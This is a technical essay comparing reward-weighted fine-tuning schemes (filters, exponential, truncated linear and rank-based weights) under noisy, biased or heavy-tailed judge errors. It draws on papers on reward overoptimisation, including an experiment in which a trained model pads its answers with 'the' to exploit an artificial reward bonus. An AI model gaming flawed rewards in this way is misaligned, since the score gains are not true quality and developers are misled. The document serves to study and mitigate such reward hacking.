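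$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

This is a straight line through the origin, so any method whose weights depend only on the score, whether through a threshold or an exponential, turns the same fraction of its score gain into true gain. Under these assumptions, random error gives no reason to prefer one shape of weight over another, although it makes every method's improvement look bigger than it is.

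Suppose quality and error both have variance 1, so half of any score gain is real. Under this model, the judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same model to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs to how much true reward a developer loses by optimising against it. The table compares exponential weights with a filter that keeps the same fraction of samples.

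| β | Effective fraction | True gain, exponential | True gain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 78% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 1.41 | 37% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.94 | 11% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.71 | 1.8% | 1.41 | 1.73 |

At β = 1.41, exponential weighting and the filter gain almost the same amount for the same effective sample size. Exponential weighting gains more when selection is lighter, because the filter ignores differences among the samples it keeps, but the filter gains more when selection is heavier, because a few very large exponential weights reduce the effective sample size. At β = 0.5, the effective sample size is 0.03% of the total, or about three samples in 10,000.

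The equal conversion rate depends on quality being normally distributed. If the errors are normal but quality is not, the line becomes a curve. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives the curve's slope at each score as the variance in quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error. The slope is never negative, so a higher score never predicts a worse answer. But if answers are either right (+1) or wrong (−1), in equal numbers, an answer scoring 4 is almost certainly right. Hardly any variance in quality is left at that score, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 is almost entirely due to the judge's error. Exponential weights at β = 1 still give the 5 nearly three times the weight of the 4.

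The comparison changes considerably when answers are either right or wrong, and even well-behaved random error then favours the filter. With an error variance of 1, exponential weights at β = 1.41 have an effective fraction of 44% and raise average quality by 0.61, while keeping the top 44% raises it by 0.76. Both methods raise the average score by about 1.3, so better quality accounts for 58% of the score gain from filtering but only 46% of the gain from exponential weights.

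Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of selection method matters less than the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models trained on different numbers M of comparisons, using best-of-N selection and exponential weights on pools of responses. With both methods, the reference reward that stood in for true quality rose in proportion to the square root of log M. This result describes only the shape of the curve, so one method could still yield a higher reward than the other.

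There is stronger evidence that not all error is independent and well-behaved. On the straight line above, true quality always rises with the average score. But in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the reference reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The paper concludes that either the noise breaks the model's assumptions, for example by having a heavier tail, or there is some other kind of error.

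### A bias shared by many answers

One such error is a preference for a feature such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how this can arise. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to the score of every answer with the feature, and the rest of the score is independent of the feature. Exponential weighting multiplies the weight of each such answer by exp(b/β), so the odds of the feature (the share of answers with it divided by the share without) rise by the same factor. With b = 0.5 and β = 1, the factor is 1.65. If half the answers had the feature before training, 62% have it afterwards.

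The effective fraction at that temperature is about 37%, so the fair comparison is a filter that keeps the top 37%. If the feature is rare, the cutoff lies 0.34 standard deviations above the average. About 56% of answers with the bonus clear it, compared with 37% of those without, which multiplies the odds of the feature among the kept answers by 1.53. If half the answers have the feature, the factor is 1.68, slightly worse than for exponential weights. So filtering offers no real protection here. A half-point bonus given to many answers pushes many of them over the cutoff, whereas a single enormous error in the eight-revision example could let in at most one answer.

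A higher temperature doesn't improve the trade-off either. The true gain is Var(q)/β and the logarithm of the odds factor is b/β, so doubling β halves both, and the model picks up the same amount of bias per unit of true improvement. A higher temperature does make the step smaller, which gives the developer time to notice that the answers are getting longer.

### Compounding over rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling new answers from the trained model and scoring them again. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of this repetition for image generators, and the result carries over directly. If the model fits the weighted data perfectly in each round and the scores don't change, its distribution after N rounds is the original distribution multiplied by w to the power N. With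 exponential weights, this factor is exp(Ns/β), so N rounds at temperature β are equivalent to one round at β/N.

A temperature that is cautious for one round may not be cautious over several. Five rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 1. In the eight-revision example, the bad revision's share rises from 24% after the first round at β = 5 to 87% after the fifth. With more rounds, the model converges on whichever answer has the highest score.

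A fixed threshold doesn't compound in this way. Its weights are 0 and 1, and raising them to any power leaves them unchanged, so the bad revision's share stays at 25% in every round. The share does grow if the developer raises the threshold as the model improves. Keeping the top half of the eight revisions in each round leaves four, then two, and then only the bad one.

The length bias multiplies a feature's odds by 12.2 over five rounds at β = 1, so a feature that starts in 10% of answers appears in 58% after five rounds and 94% after ten. Keeping the top 37% in every round also compounds the bias, but more slowly, raising the odds of a rare feature 3.6-fold over five rounds. The average score also rises more slowly, by 2.8 standard deviations compared with 5, because each cut removes some of the spread that the next round could select on, while exponential weighting leaves a normal distribution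 just as wide as before. The bias per unit of improvement is about the same for both methods.

Real models don't fit perfectly, and developers usually limit how far they move from the original, as Fan and colleagues do with a penalty on that distance. A later paper from the same group, *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the penalty only partly prevents the loss of diversity. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on an automatic score for how well a picture matches its prompt. Its diversity score fell from 4.77 to 2.54 with reward-weighted regression and to 2.73 with advantage-weighted regression, even though both runs included the penalty. The prompt-matching score rose only modestly, from 29.4 to 30.6 and 31.0 respectively. RAFT, which fine-tunes on top-ranked samples, ended with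 a diversity score of 2.14. The paper doesn't list a penalty for RAFT, so RAFT's lower diversity may not be due to the hard selection.

Another remedy is to retrain the judge between rounds, so that the same mistakes needn't carry over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a fixed amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final true reward by an amount proportional to log k. Retraining doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise, since a new judge of the same quality is just as noisy.

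### What each weight is optimal for

Each of these sets of weights gives the highest possible average score under some limit on how uneven the weights may be. We scale the weights so that their average is 1.

Suppose first that no weight may exceed a cap M. The best strategy is to give the top sample the full M, then the next, and so on until the total weight is used up. This is threshold filtering, with the top 1/M of samples weighted equally. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses the same cap in the opposite problem, where an adversary reweights the data to make a policy look as bad as possible.

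If the limit is on KL divergence, which is the average of w·log w, the optimum is the exponential weight, as in the derivation of AWR. If the limit is on the average squared weight, the optimum is a truncated linear weight, proportional to s − λ for scores s above a constant λ and zero below it. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Kumar and Amid, 2021) derives both as special cases of one formula. Its method is meant to give less weight to mislabelled training examples, so the score is the negative of the model's loss on an example, but the mathematics is the same.

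The formula comes from limiting the average of w raised to some power c greater than 1. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) shows that limits of this form are equivalent to a standard family of divergences. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes s − λ proportional to w to the power c − 1, and solving for w gives

$$w \propto \max(s-\lambda,\,0)^{1/(c-1)}$$

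At c = 2 this is the truncated linear weight. As c grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and every score above λ gets the same weight, as it would when filtering by a threshold. As c approaches 1, the curve approaches an exponential. So the methods differ in how severely the limit penalizes large weights, with the exponential the least severe and the threshold the most.

In the next table, quality and the judge's error are again normal, each with variance 1, and all three weights have an effective fraction of 37%. The last column gives the weight of a sample whose score is three standard deviations above average.

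| Weight | True gain | KL | Weight at +3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.72 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Truncated linear | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6.5 |
| Exponential | 0.71 | 0.50 | 12.2 |

The truncated linear weight necessarily gains the most because equal effective fractions mean equal average squared weights. The exponential weight gains 0.71 with half the KL divergence of the threshold. A threshold limited to a KL of 0.50 would have to keep 61% of the samples and gain only 0.45.

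The right limit depends on what the developer is worried about. KL divergence is a natural choice if the developer worries that the model will drift from the sampling policy and lose existing abilities. The exponential weight also has the practical advantage of being smooth, which is partly why *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses it instead of the truncated linear weight.

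If the main concern is the judge's errors, it is better to limit the squared weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judge's average absolute error on the weighted samples is at most its root-mean-square error on the original samples divided by the square root of the effective fraction. This bound is nearly tight for the eight revisions, where the judge's only error is 5 points on one answer, giving a root-mean-square error of 1.77. At β = 1, the bound is 4.38 and the actual weighted error is 4.37.

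*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds an algorithm on this inequality, using truncated linear weights to choose among sampled answers. With a suitable temperature, the loss from judge error is the smallest that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. The paper cites an earlier proof that exponential weights can miss this guarantee at every temperature. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary judge's errors may do much less harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support from policies trained on flawed rewards in several environments. A penalty based on squared weights was less sensitive to its coefficient than a KL penalty and often led to higher true reward. But those policies were trained by reinforcement learning, with the penalty applied to the states and actions they visited, which differs considerably from fine-tuning on a fixed set of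 scored answers.

A cap guarantees that no error can count more than M times as much as it would in plain fine-tuning, which is a cruder guarantee but easier to reason about. Filtering at 0 keeps four of the eight revisions, so M is 2. This filtering doubles the judge's average absolute error from 0.625 to 1.25, the most this cap allows.

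## How judge errors are distributed and what rescaling does

A cap on the weights matters most when a judge occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed such errors mathematically and then looked for them in two reward models. They split each score into the answer's true quality and an error, and asked whether limiting KL divergence stops a model from exploiting the error. They showed that this depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

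### Heavy tails

An error z has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one. Formally, e^{tx}·P(z > x) grows without limit for every positive t, however small. This is enough to break exponential weights. The average of exp(z/β) can't be smaller than the contribution from errors above x, so

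$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z/\beta}\big] \ge e^{x/\beta}\,P(z > x)$$

With a heavy tail, the right-hand side grows without limit as x increases, so the average weight is infinite at every temperature. If the error is independent of quality, the normaliser Z(x) is infinite too, and the target policy π* doesn't exist.

Any real batch has a finite average weight, but a single sample tends to dominate it. One in 10,000 normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 3.7. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, one in 10,000 exceeds 12.8. At β = 1, the corresponding weights are 41 and about 370,000. In a batch of 10,000, the sample with the largest t-distributed error would probably outweigh all the others combined. A larger batch doesn't solve this, because it tends to contain larger errors.

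Exponential tails are the borderline case. If the chance of an error exceeding x is exp(−x/k), the average weight is β/(β − k) when the temperature β is above k and infinite otherwise. With k = 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives an average weight of 2, and a temperature of 0.5 gives an infinite one.

Limiting KL divergence from the original policy doesn't help when judge errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then raise the average score by an arbitrarily large amount, at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, without improving true quality. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises the average error by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average error by 15, but its KL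 divergence is only 0.0003.

The light-tailed result is much more encouraging. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

Filtering has the same weakness at extreme cutoffs. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the answers that pass the cutoff eventually become no better than average as it rises, because a very high score is most likely due to a very large error. They also simulated best-of-N selection with N up to 65,536. With normal errors, true quality rose throughout. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first but began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations they tried. A filter that keeps the top half of the samples is far less selective than this.

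### Tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how heavy a distribution's tail is. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

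Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. Selecting high-scoring ordinary answers would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

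This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but it isn't conclusive. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the measurements are of scores, so the tail of the errors can only be inferred. To show what a heavy tail would do, Kwa and colleagues had to add one artificially. They trained Pythia 1B by reinforcement learning on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Although the training aimed for a fixed KL divergence, the model filled its answers with "the", and its reward passed a billion.

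Later papers propose remedies but don't establish how common the problem is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. When the weights average 1, the order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared weight, so limiting it limits the average squared weight. It kept the reward closer to the reference reward than a KL penalty did, but the researchers had made the rewards in these tests heavy-tailed or attacked them with adversarial tokens. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and use the estimate to move between exponential and truncated linear weights when choosing among sampled answers. However, their scores run from 0 to 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many answers score close to 1, which is a different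 property from the one that makes the average weight infinite.

### Reliability across the score range

Light tails don't guarantee that stricter selection helps, because errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the average quality of the answers that clear a cutoff of 1 is 0.74, and it falls to 0.57 at a cutoff of 2 and 0.34 at a cutoff of 3. About 97% of the answers scoring above 3 are middling ones that got lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high cutoffs as 0. It works out at 1, because the better middling answers clear a high cutoff more often, but quality still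 stops improving.)

They suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that partly resembles this example. They generated ten programs for each of 164 coding problems, grouped programs with similar scores, and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share was consistent for high and low scores but varied more for scores in between. The same pattern appeared on two other coding benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems.

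Some of that variation would occur even with a perfect judge. If programs either pass or fail, the standard deviation of the success rate across repetitions is 2.3 times as large for a group with a true rate of 50% as for an equally large group with a true rate of 95%. The plots therefore show that a middling score is weak evidence of whether a particular program works, but they don't establish that the reward model is worse in the middle.

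The researchers then trained models on different selections of samples. R² is the share of the variation in correctness that a linear function of the score accounts for. The last two columns give the percentage of problems from two coding benchmarks that the trained model solved on its first attempt.

| Samples used for training | R² | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
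| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 |
| Best half the time, otherwise a random other | 0.841 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 |
| Above a threshold | 0.621 | 80.5 | 71.2 |
| Weighted by the cube of the score's size | 0.946 | 81.9 | 76.5 |

The R² values are high partly because they describe group averages, not individual programs. They also depend on the spread of the scores. Keeping only the best and worst programs widens it and would raise R² even if the judge were equally accurate everywhere. The paper gives two values for the third row, 0.841 and 0.922, both for the same starting policy.

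All these runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than weighted regression. Unlike weighted regression, PPO can lower the probability of a bad answer, so reliably low scores are useful in PPO training. This probably explains why training PPO on the best samples alone did so badly, while supervised fine-tuning on the best samples (RAFT) raised the HumanEval result from 74.2% to 76.9%. For weighted regression, the useful finding is that high scores were fairly trustworthy on these tasks, although one program that converts fractions to decimals got a high score despite combining two correct approaches with misplaced brackets.

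### Calibration and ties

A judge can rank answers correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. Calibration is how well the size of a score matches what actually happens. When a reward model trained on pairs scores one answer d higher than another, it predicts odds of e^d to 1 that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 means 88%. At β = 1, the ratio of the two answers' exponential weights equals these odds.

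Suppose people prefer the higher-scoring answer only 73% of the time when the scores differ by 2, a difference that a calibrated judge would score as 1. If the judge stretches all differences by this factor of two, β = 1 acts like β = 0.5 with a calibrated judge, and doubling β fixes the problem. A value of β copied from another project is therefore only useful if the two judges' scores have a similar spread. No single β can correct a judge that exaggerates differences on some prompts and understates them on others. Changing β also leaves the level of the scores on each prompt arbitrary.

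Language models used as judges raise different problems, including ties and rounding. If a judge gives twenty answers one 9, seven 8s, nine 7s and three 6s, keeping the top quarter means keeping the 9 and an arbitrary four of the seven 8s. Exponential weights treat tied answers equally, but they magnify rounding errors. If two answers deserve 7.4 and 7.6 but get 7 and 8, then at β = 1 the second gets 2.7 times the weight of the first instead of 1.2 times. A finer scale may not solve this. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. If the judge's marks vary between runs, averaging several runs breaks some of the ties.

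Measurements of calibration have given mixed results. *PRECISE* (2026) tested how well two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Sonnet gave nearly all relevant documents at least 0.5, mostly 0.8 or more, and gave most irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. Haiku did slightly worse. The paper calls Sonnet's calibration excellent, but these results only show that its scores separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones well. They don't show whether 80% of the documents scoring 0.8 were relevant, which good calibration would require.

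*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes that kind of comparison for 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of its measures is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by the judge's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. As the title suggests, the paper treats overconfidence as the main problem. If a judge is 90% confident but right only 75% of the time, its confidence implies odds of 9 to 1 when the true odds are 3 to 1. The ratio between weights based on those odds would be three times too large.

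*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of answers labelled by people to correct the average result from judges that only accept or reject. The correction can be large. If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones, then on a hard prompt where only 10% of answers are good, it accepts 27% of all answers, and two thirds of those are bad. A correction can recover the true 10%, which is what an evaluation needs, but it doesn't identify the bad answers in the filtered training set.

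### Shifting and stretching the scores

These faults affect the training methods differently. Suppose a prompt has three answers, which a judge scores as 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the highest-scoring answer's share of the total weight with those scores, with 10 added to each, and with each doubled.

| Method | Original | Add 10 | Double | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at 2.5 | 100% | 33% | 50% | shift and scale |
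| Percentile filter, top third | 100% | 100% | 100% | neither |
| Exponential weights, β = 1, normalised | 67% | 67% | 87% | scale |
| Linear weights | 50% | 36% | 50% | shift |

A percentile filter selects the same answers after any change that preserves the order of the scores, including uneven stretching, but only if it compares answers to the same prompt. A percentile taken over a whole dataset still favours prompts on which the judge happens to score high, as RWR does.

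If the judge is well calibrated, a wider spread of scores means bigger differences in quality. Exponential weights use that information, but a percentile filter loses it because it ignores the scale of the scores.

### Replacing scores with ranks

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) keeps the exponential target policy but replaces each score with a rank. Before training, the starting model writes several reference answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. A training sample's quantile reward R_q is the share of reference answers that score no higher than it does. A sample that matches or beats 17 of 20 reference answers gets 0.85.

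If the scores are continuous, the quantile rewards of answers from the starting model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One tenth of them must fall in the lowest tenth, and so on. The normaliser is then the same for every prompt and has an exact formula:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

With raw scores, Z has to be estimated by sampling. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would require more than 10⁴⁰ answers per prompt.

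They use Z in a squared-error loss instead of a weighted likelihood:

$$\left(R_q - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where π_ref is the starting model. At the start of training, this loss raises the probability of answers whose R_q exceeds β log Z and lowers the probability of the rest. At β = 0.1 the dividing line is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the starting model's own answers become more likely.

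The ranks could equally serve as the scores in exponential weights, although Matrenok and colleagues didn't test this. No rank exceeds 1, so the largest weight is e^{1/β}. Dividing it by the average weight Z gives

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}$$

for small β. At β = 0.1, no answer could count for more than about ten times the average, whether its score was slightly or absurdly above the rest. The effective sample size would be about 2β, or 20% of the samples, however heavy the tail of the raw scores. But an overrated answer still comes first in the ranking. In the eight-revision example, the bad revision would get 71% of the weight at β = 0.1.

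Ranks also discard the gaps between scores. If scores are normally distributed, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises the rank from 0.50 to 0.84, while moving from two to three raises it only from 0.977 to 0.999. At β = 0.1, the first step multiplies the exponential weight by 30 and the second by 1.2. Ranking therefore exaggerates differences in the crowded middle, where Zhang, Shen and colleagues found scores least informative. It also spreads answers that score between 7.00 and 7.05 on one prompt over the same range as answers that score between 2 and 9 on another, so differences that may be pure noise get full weight. A developer can apply a further function to the ranks, for instance to fit them to an assumed normal distribution, and still calculate Z, but this doesn't recover the actual gaps.

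Coarse marks need a different formula for Z. Suppose 20% of reference answers get a 6, 50% a 7 and 30% an 8. Their quantile rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, far from evenly spread. At β = 0.1 the correct Z is 3.2 times the value from the continuous formula, which would therefore make the model's target probabilities add up to about 325%. Matrenok and colleagues give a version that estimates the frequency of each mark, intended for judges with fewer than ten possible marks, but their experiments don't focus on this case.

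The table compares QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of answers. DPO uses only which answer is better, SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, and REBEL uses the difference between the two scores. The first four result columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, for two models and two training datasets. The last column gives the average percentage of tests that the Llama model's programs passed on LeetCode problems.

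| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, sometimes by a small margin. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. On LeetCode, fine-tuning only on correct solutions reached 18.8%, slightly below the starting model. REBEL, which keeps the score gaps, did worse than QRPO throughout. But REBEL also learns from pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. None of the baselines was reward-weighted or advantage-weighted regression.

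QRPO needed little precision in the ranks to get its chat results. On Magpie-Air, it used a single reference answer per prompt, so each sample's quantile reward was either 0 or 1. Extra reference answers barely helped there because many of the training answers came from a stronger model and scored above almost anything the starting model wrote. When the starting model wrote the training answers, performance improved steadily with more reference answers.

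## Binary against exponential weights on the same recorded data

*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compares two binary weighting rules with an exponential one for training simulated robots on fixed sets of recorded actions. All three rules used the same data, network and form of loss, so the experiment isolates the effect of the weight function better than the comparison of QRPO with REBEL does.

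### One critic, three rules

AWR calculates an action's advantage from the rewards that followed it. Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) instead calculates it with a critic, a second network that predicts Q(x, a), the expected discounted reward if a robot takes action a in state x and then follows the current policy. Training moves Q(x, a) towards the reward recorded for that step plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. Because this target includes the critic's own predictions, an error about one state can spread to the states before it.

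The critic helps by averaging out luck. Wang and colleagues give an example with two levers. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the second always pays 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first. Exponential weights based on each pull's own payoff make the policy choose the first lever more often at every temperature, because its lucky pulls get the largest weights. A filter on the payoffs keeps the first lever's lucky pulls and all of the second lever's pulls. There are equal numbers of each, so the policy chooses both levers equally often. An accurate critic assigns the levers values of 0.5 and 0.9, and a binary rule based on those values keeps only pulls of the second.

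For each recorded action, CRR samples four actions from the current policy in the same state and averages the critic's values for them. The advantage A is the critic's value for the recorded action minus this average.

| Rule | Weight of the recorded action |
|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if its value exceeds the average of the four, otherwise 0 |
| Binary max | 1 if its value exceeds the highest of the four, otherwise 0 |
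| Exponential | exp(A/β) with β = 1, capped at 20 to keep training stable |

Suppose the critic values the four sampled actions at 47, 49, 51 and 53, and the recorded action at 52. The binary rule keeps the recorded action, binary max drops it, and the exponential rule gives it a weight of 7.4. If the recorded action were valued at 49 instead, both binary rules would drop it, but the exponential rule would give it a weight of 0.37.

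Both cutoffs rise as the policy improves. If recorded actions were exactly as good as the policy's own, about half would pass the binary rule and a fifth would pass binary max, since each of the five actions would be equally likely to be the best.

### Scores by task

The table shows average scores for groups of tasks, with three training runs per task.

| Tasks | Plain imitation | Exponential | Binary | Binary max |
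|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six simpler control tasks | 387 | 695 | 745 | 764 |
| Inserting a ball or a peg | 355 | 506 | 510 | 482 |
| Humanoid-run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid in a corridor, with gaps or walls | 169 | 629 | 307 | 170 |
| Rodent crossing gaps | 463 | 957 | 492 | 392 |
| Three other rodent tasks | 352 | 477 | 508 | 515 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 165 | 326 | 333 | 328 |

The binary rules did better on five of the six simpler tasks, which include swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body walk. On the sixth, cheetah-run, the exponential rule scored 577, against 453 and 415 for the binary rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that exponential weights are too permissive on simple tasks, because the policy still copies inferior actions when the good ones alone would be enough. The exponential rule did better on the humanoid tasks, by much larger margins.

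An extra step in the evaluation complicates the comparison. For the published scores, the trained policy proposed several actions and the system picked one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so even the policies trained with binary weights used exponential weights when they acted. This step doesn't explain the humanoid-run result, since the scores without it were 586 for the exponential rule, 417 for binary and 226 for binary max.

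The second complication is that each score comes from the best snapshot saved during a training run. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) object that this often overestimates performance and that a developer with only recorded data couldn't identify the best snapshot. Reporting the best snapshot would also hide a decline late in training, which Wang and colleagues themselves expect on some tasks. Their critic increasingly overrated recorded actions relative to the policy's own as training went on. The share of actions passing binary max rose as the policy improved, when it should have fallen.

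### The data-starvation explanation

On humanoid-run, the binary rule kept an average of 10–12% of the recorded actions, and binary max kept 2–5%. Wang and colleagues speculate that this left too few examples to learn a difficult task.

The humanoid-run scores fit this explanation. Binary max did worse than plain imitation, which copied every action, good or bad. The actions that passed should have been better on average, so something must have outweighed their quality. A shortage of data could do that, but so could a critic whose highest ratings are often wrong. The paper doesn't report a test that could separate the two, such as imitating a random 3% of the actions. The shortage would be harmful in itself if that did far worse than imitating everything, and the critic's selection would be adding little if it did about as badly as binary max.

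The rodent tasks fit this pattern less well. All four use the same body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, and the animal must navigate using an unsteady camera on its head. Exponential weights scored almost twice as high as binary ones at crossing gaps, but slightly lower on average on the other three tasks, so a complex body is not enough to make filtering fail. The share of actions that the binary filter keeps on each task might explain the difference, but the paper reports this share only for humanoid-run.

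Kang and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a cruder filter, which keeps the 10% of recorded episodes with the highest total reward. Imitating only these episodes instead of all of them lowered the score from 79.6 to 1.9 on human demonstrations of handling a pen, from 64.9 to 3.8 on one kitchen task, and from 328 to 98 on cheetah-run. On recordings that mixed a mediocre policy with an expert one, the filter raised the score from 47.0 to 86.4 for a simulated cheetah and from 55.4 to 102.1 for a one-legged hopper. These results fit the starvation explanation, because discarding 90% of the data does little harm if the rest still contains plenty of expert behaviour. Cheetah-run is also the simple task on which CRR's binary rules lost. But they didn't investigate the cause, and a filter on whole episodes also discards good actions from bad episodes.

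I find starvation plausible, but it wouldn't show that binary weights are worse than exponential ones.

A filter with a lower cutoff would have kept more data, and exponential weights can be just as selective as a filter. If advantages are normally distributed and the weights are uncapped, the effective sample size of exponential weights is 11% of the data when β is about two thirds of the advantages' standard deviation, and 3.5% when β is slightly over half of it. Wang and colleagues don't report this figure for their exponential weights, so the humanoid results may depend more on how selective each rule was than on whether its weights were binary or exponential.

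*Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) treats binary filtering as the limit of exponential weighting as the temperature β approaches zero, because the weights of negative advantages vanish. This holds with CRR's cap, since every positive advantage eventually reaches a weight of 20. Without a cap, the weights of positive advantages don't become equal. At β = 0.1, advantages of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 2.7 and 7.4, and the ratio grows as β falls. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 3 on a few tasks and saw little effect. That is hard to reconcile with the large gap on humanoid-run, unless the choice of rule hardly matters on those tasks or the advantages were too small for the cap to take effect.

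### Soft and hard weights in SPAR

*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) varies the cutoff and the temperature separately. It first trains a policy by plain imitation and freezes it, then trains a second network to correct the policy's actions. The advantage is an action's value minus the value of the frozen policy's action, with the difference divided by the disagreement among several critics. "Soft" weights keep every action, while "hard" weights are zero unless the advantage is positive. Among the actions kept, the weights are either exp(advantage/β) or all equal. Hard, equal weights therefore correspond to CRR's binary rule, and soft, exponential weights to its exponential rule without the cap.

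The scores below are on a normalised scale where 100 corresponds to an expert.

| Task | Weights | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Soft | 88.7 | 94.9 | 101.5 | 99.0 |
| Hopper | Hard | 90.9 | 97.1 | 101.9 | 98.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Soft | 90.9 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
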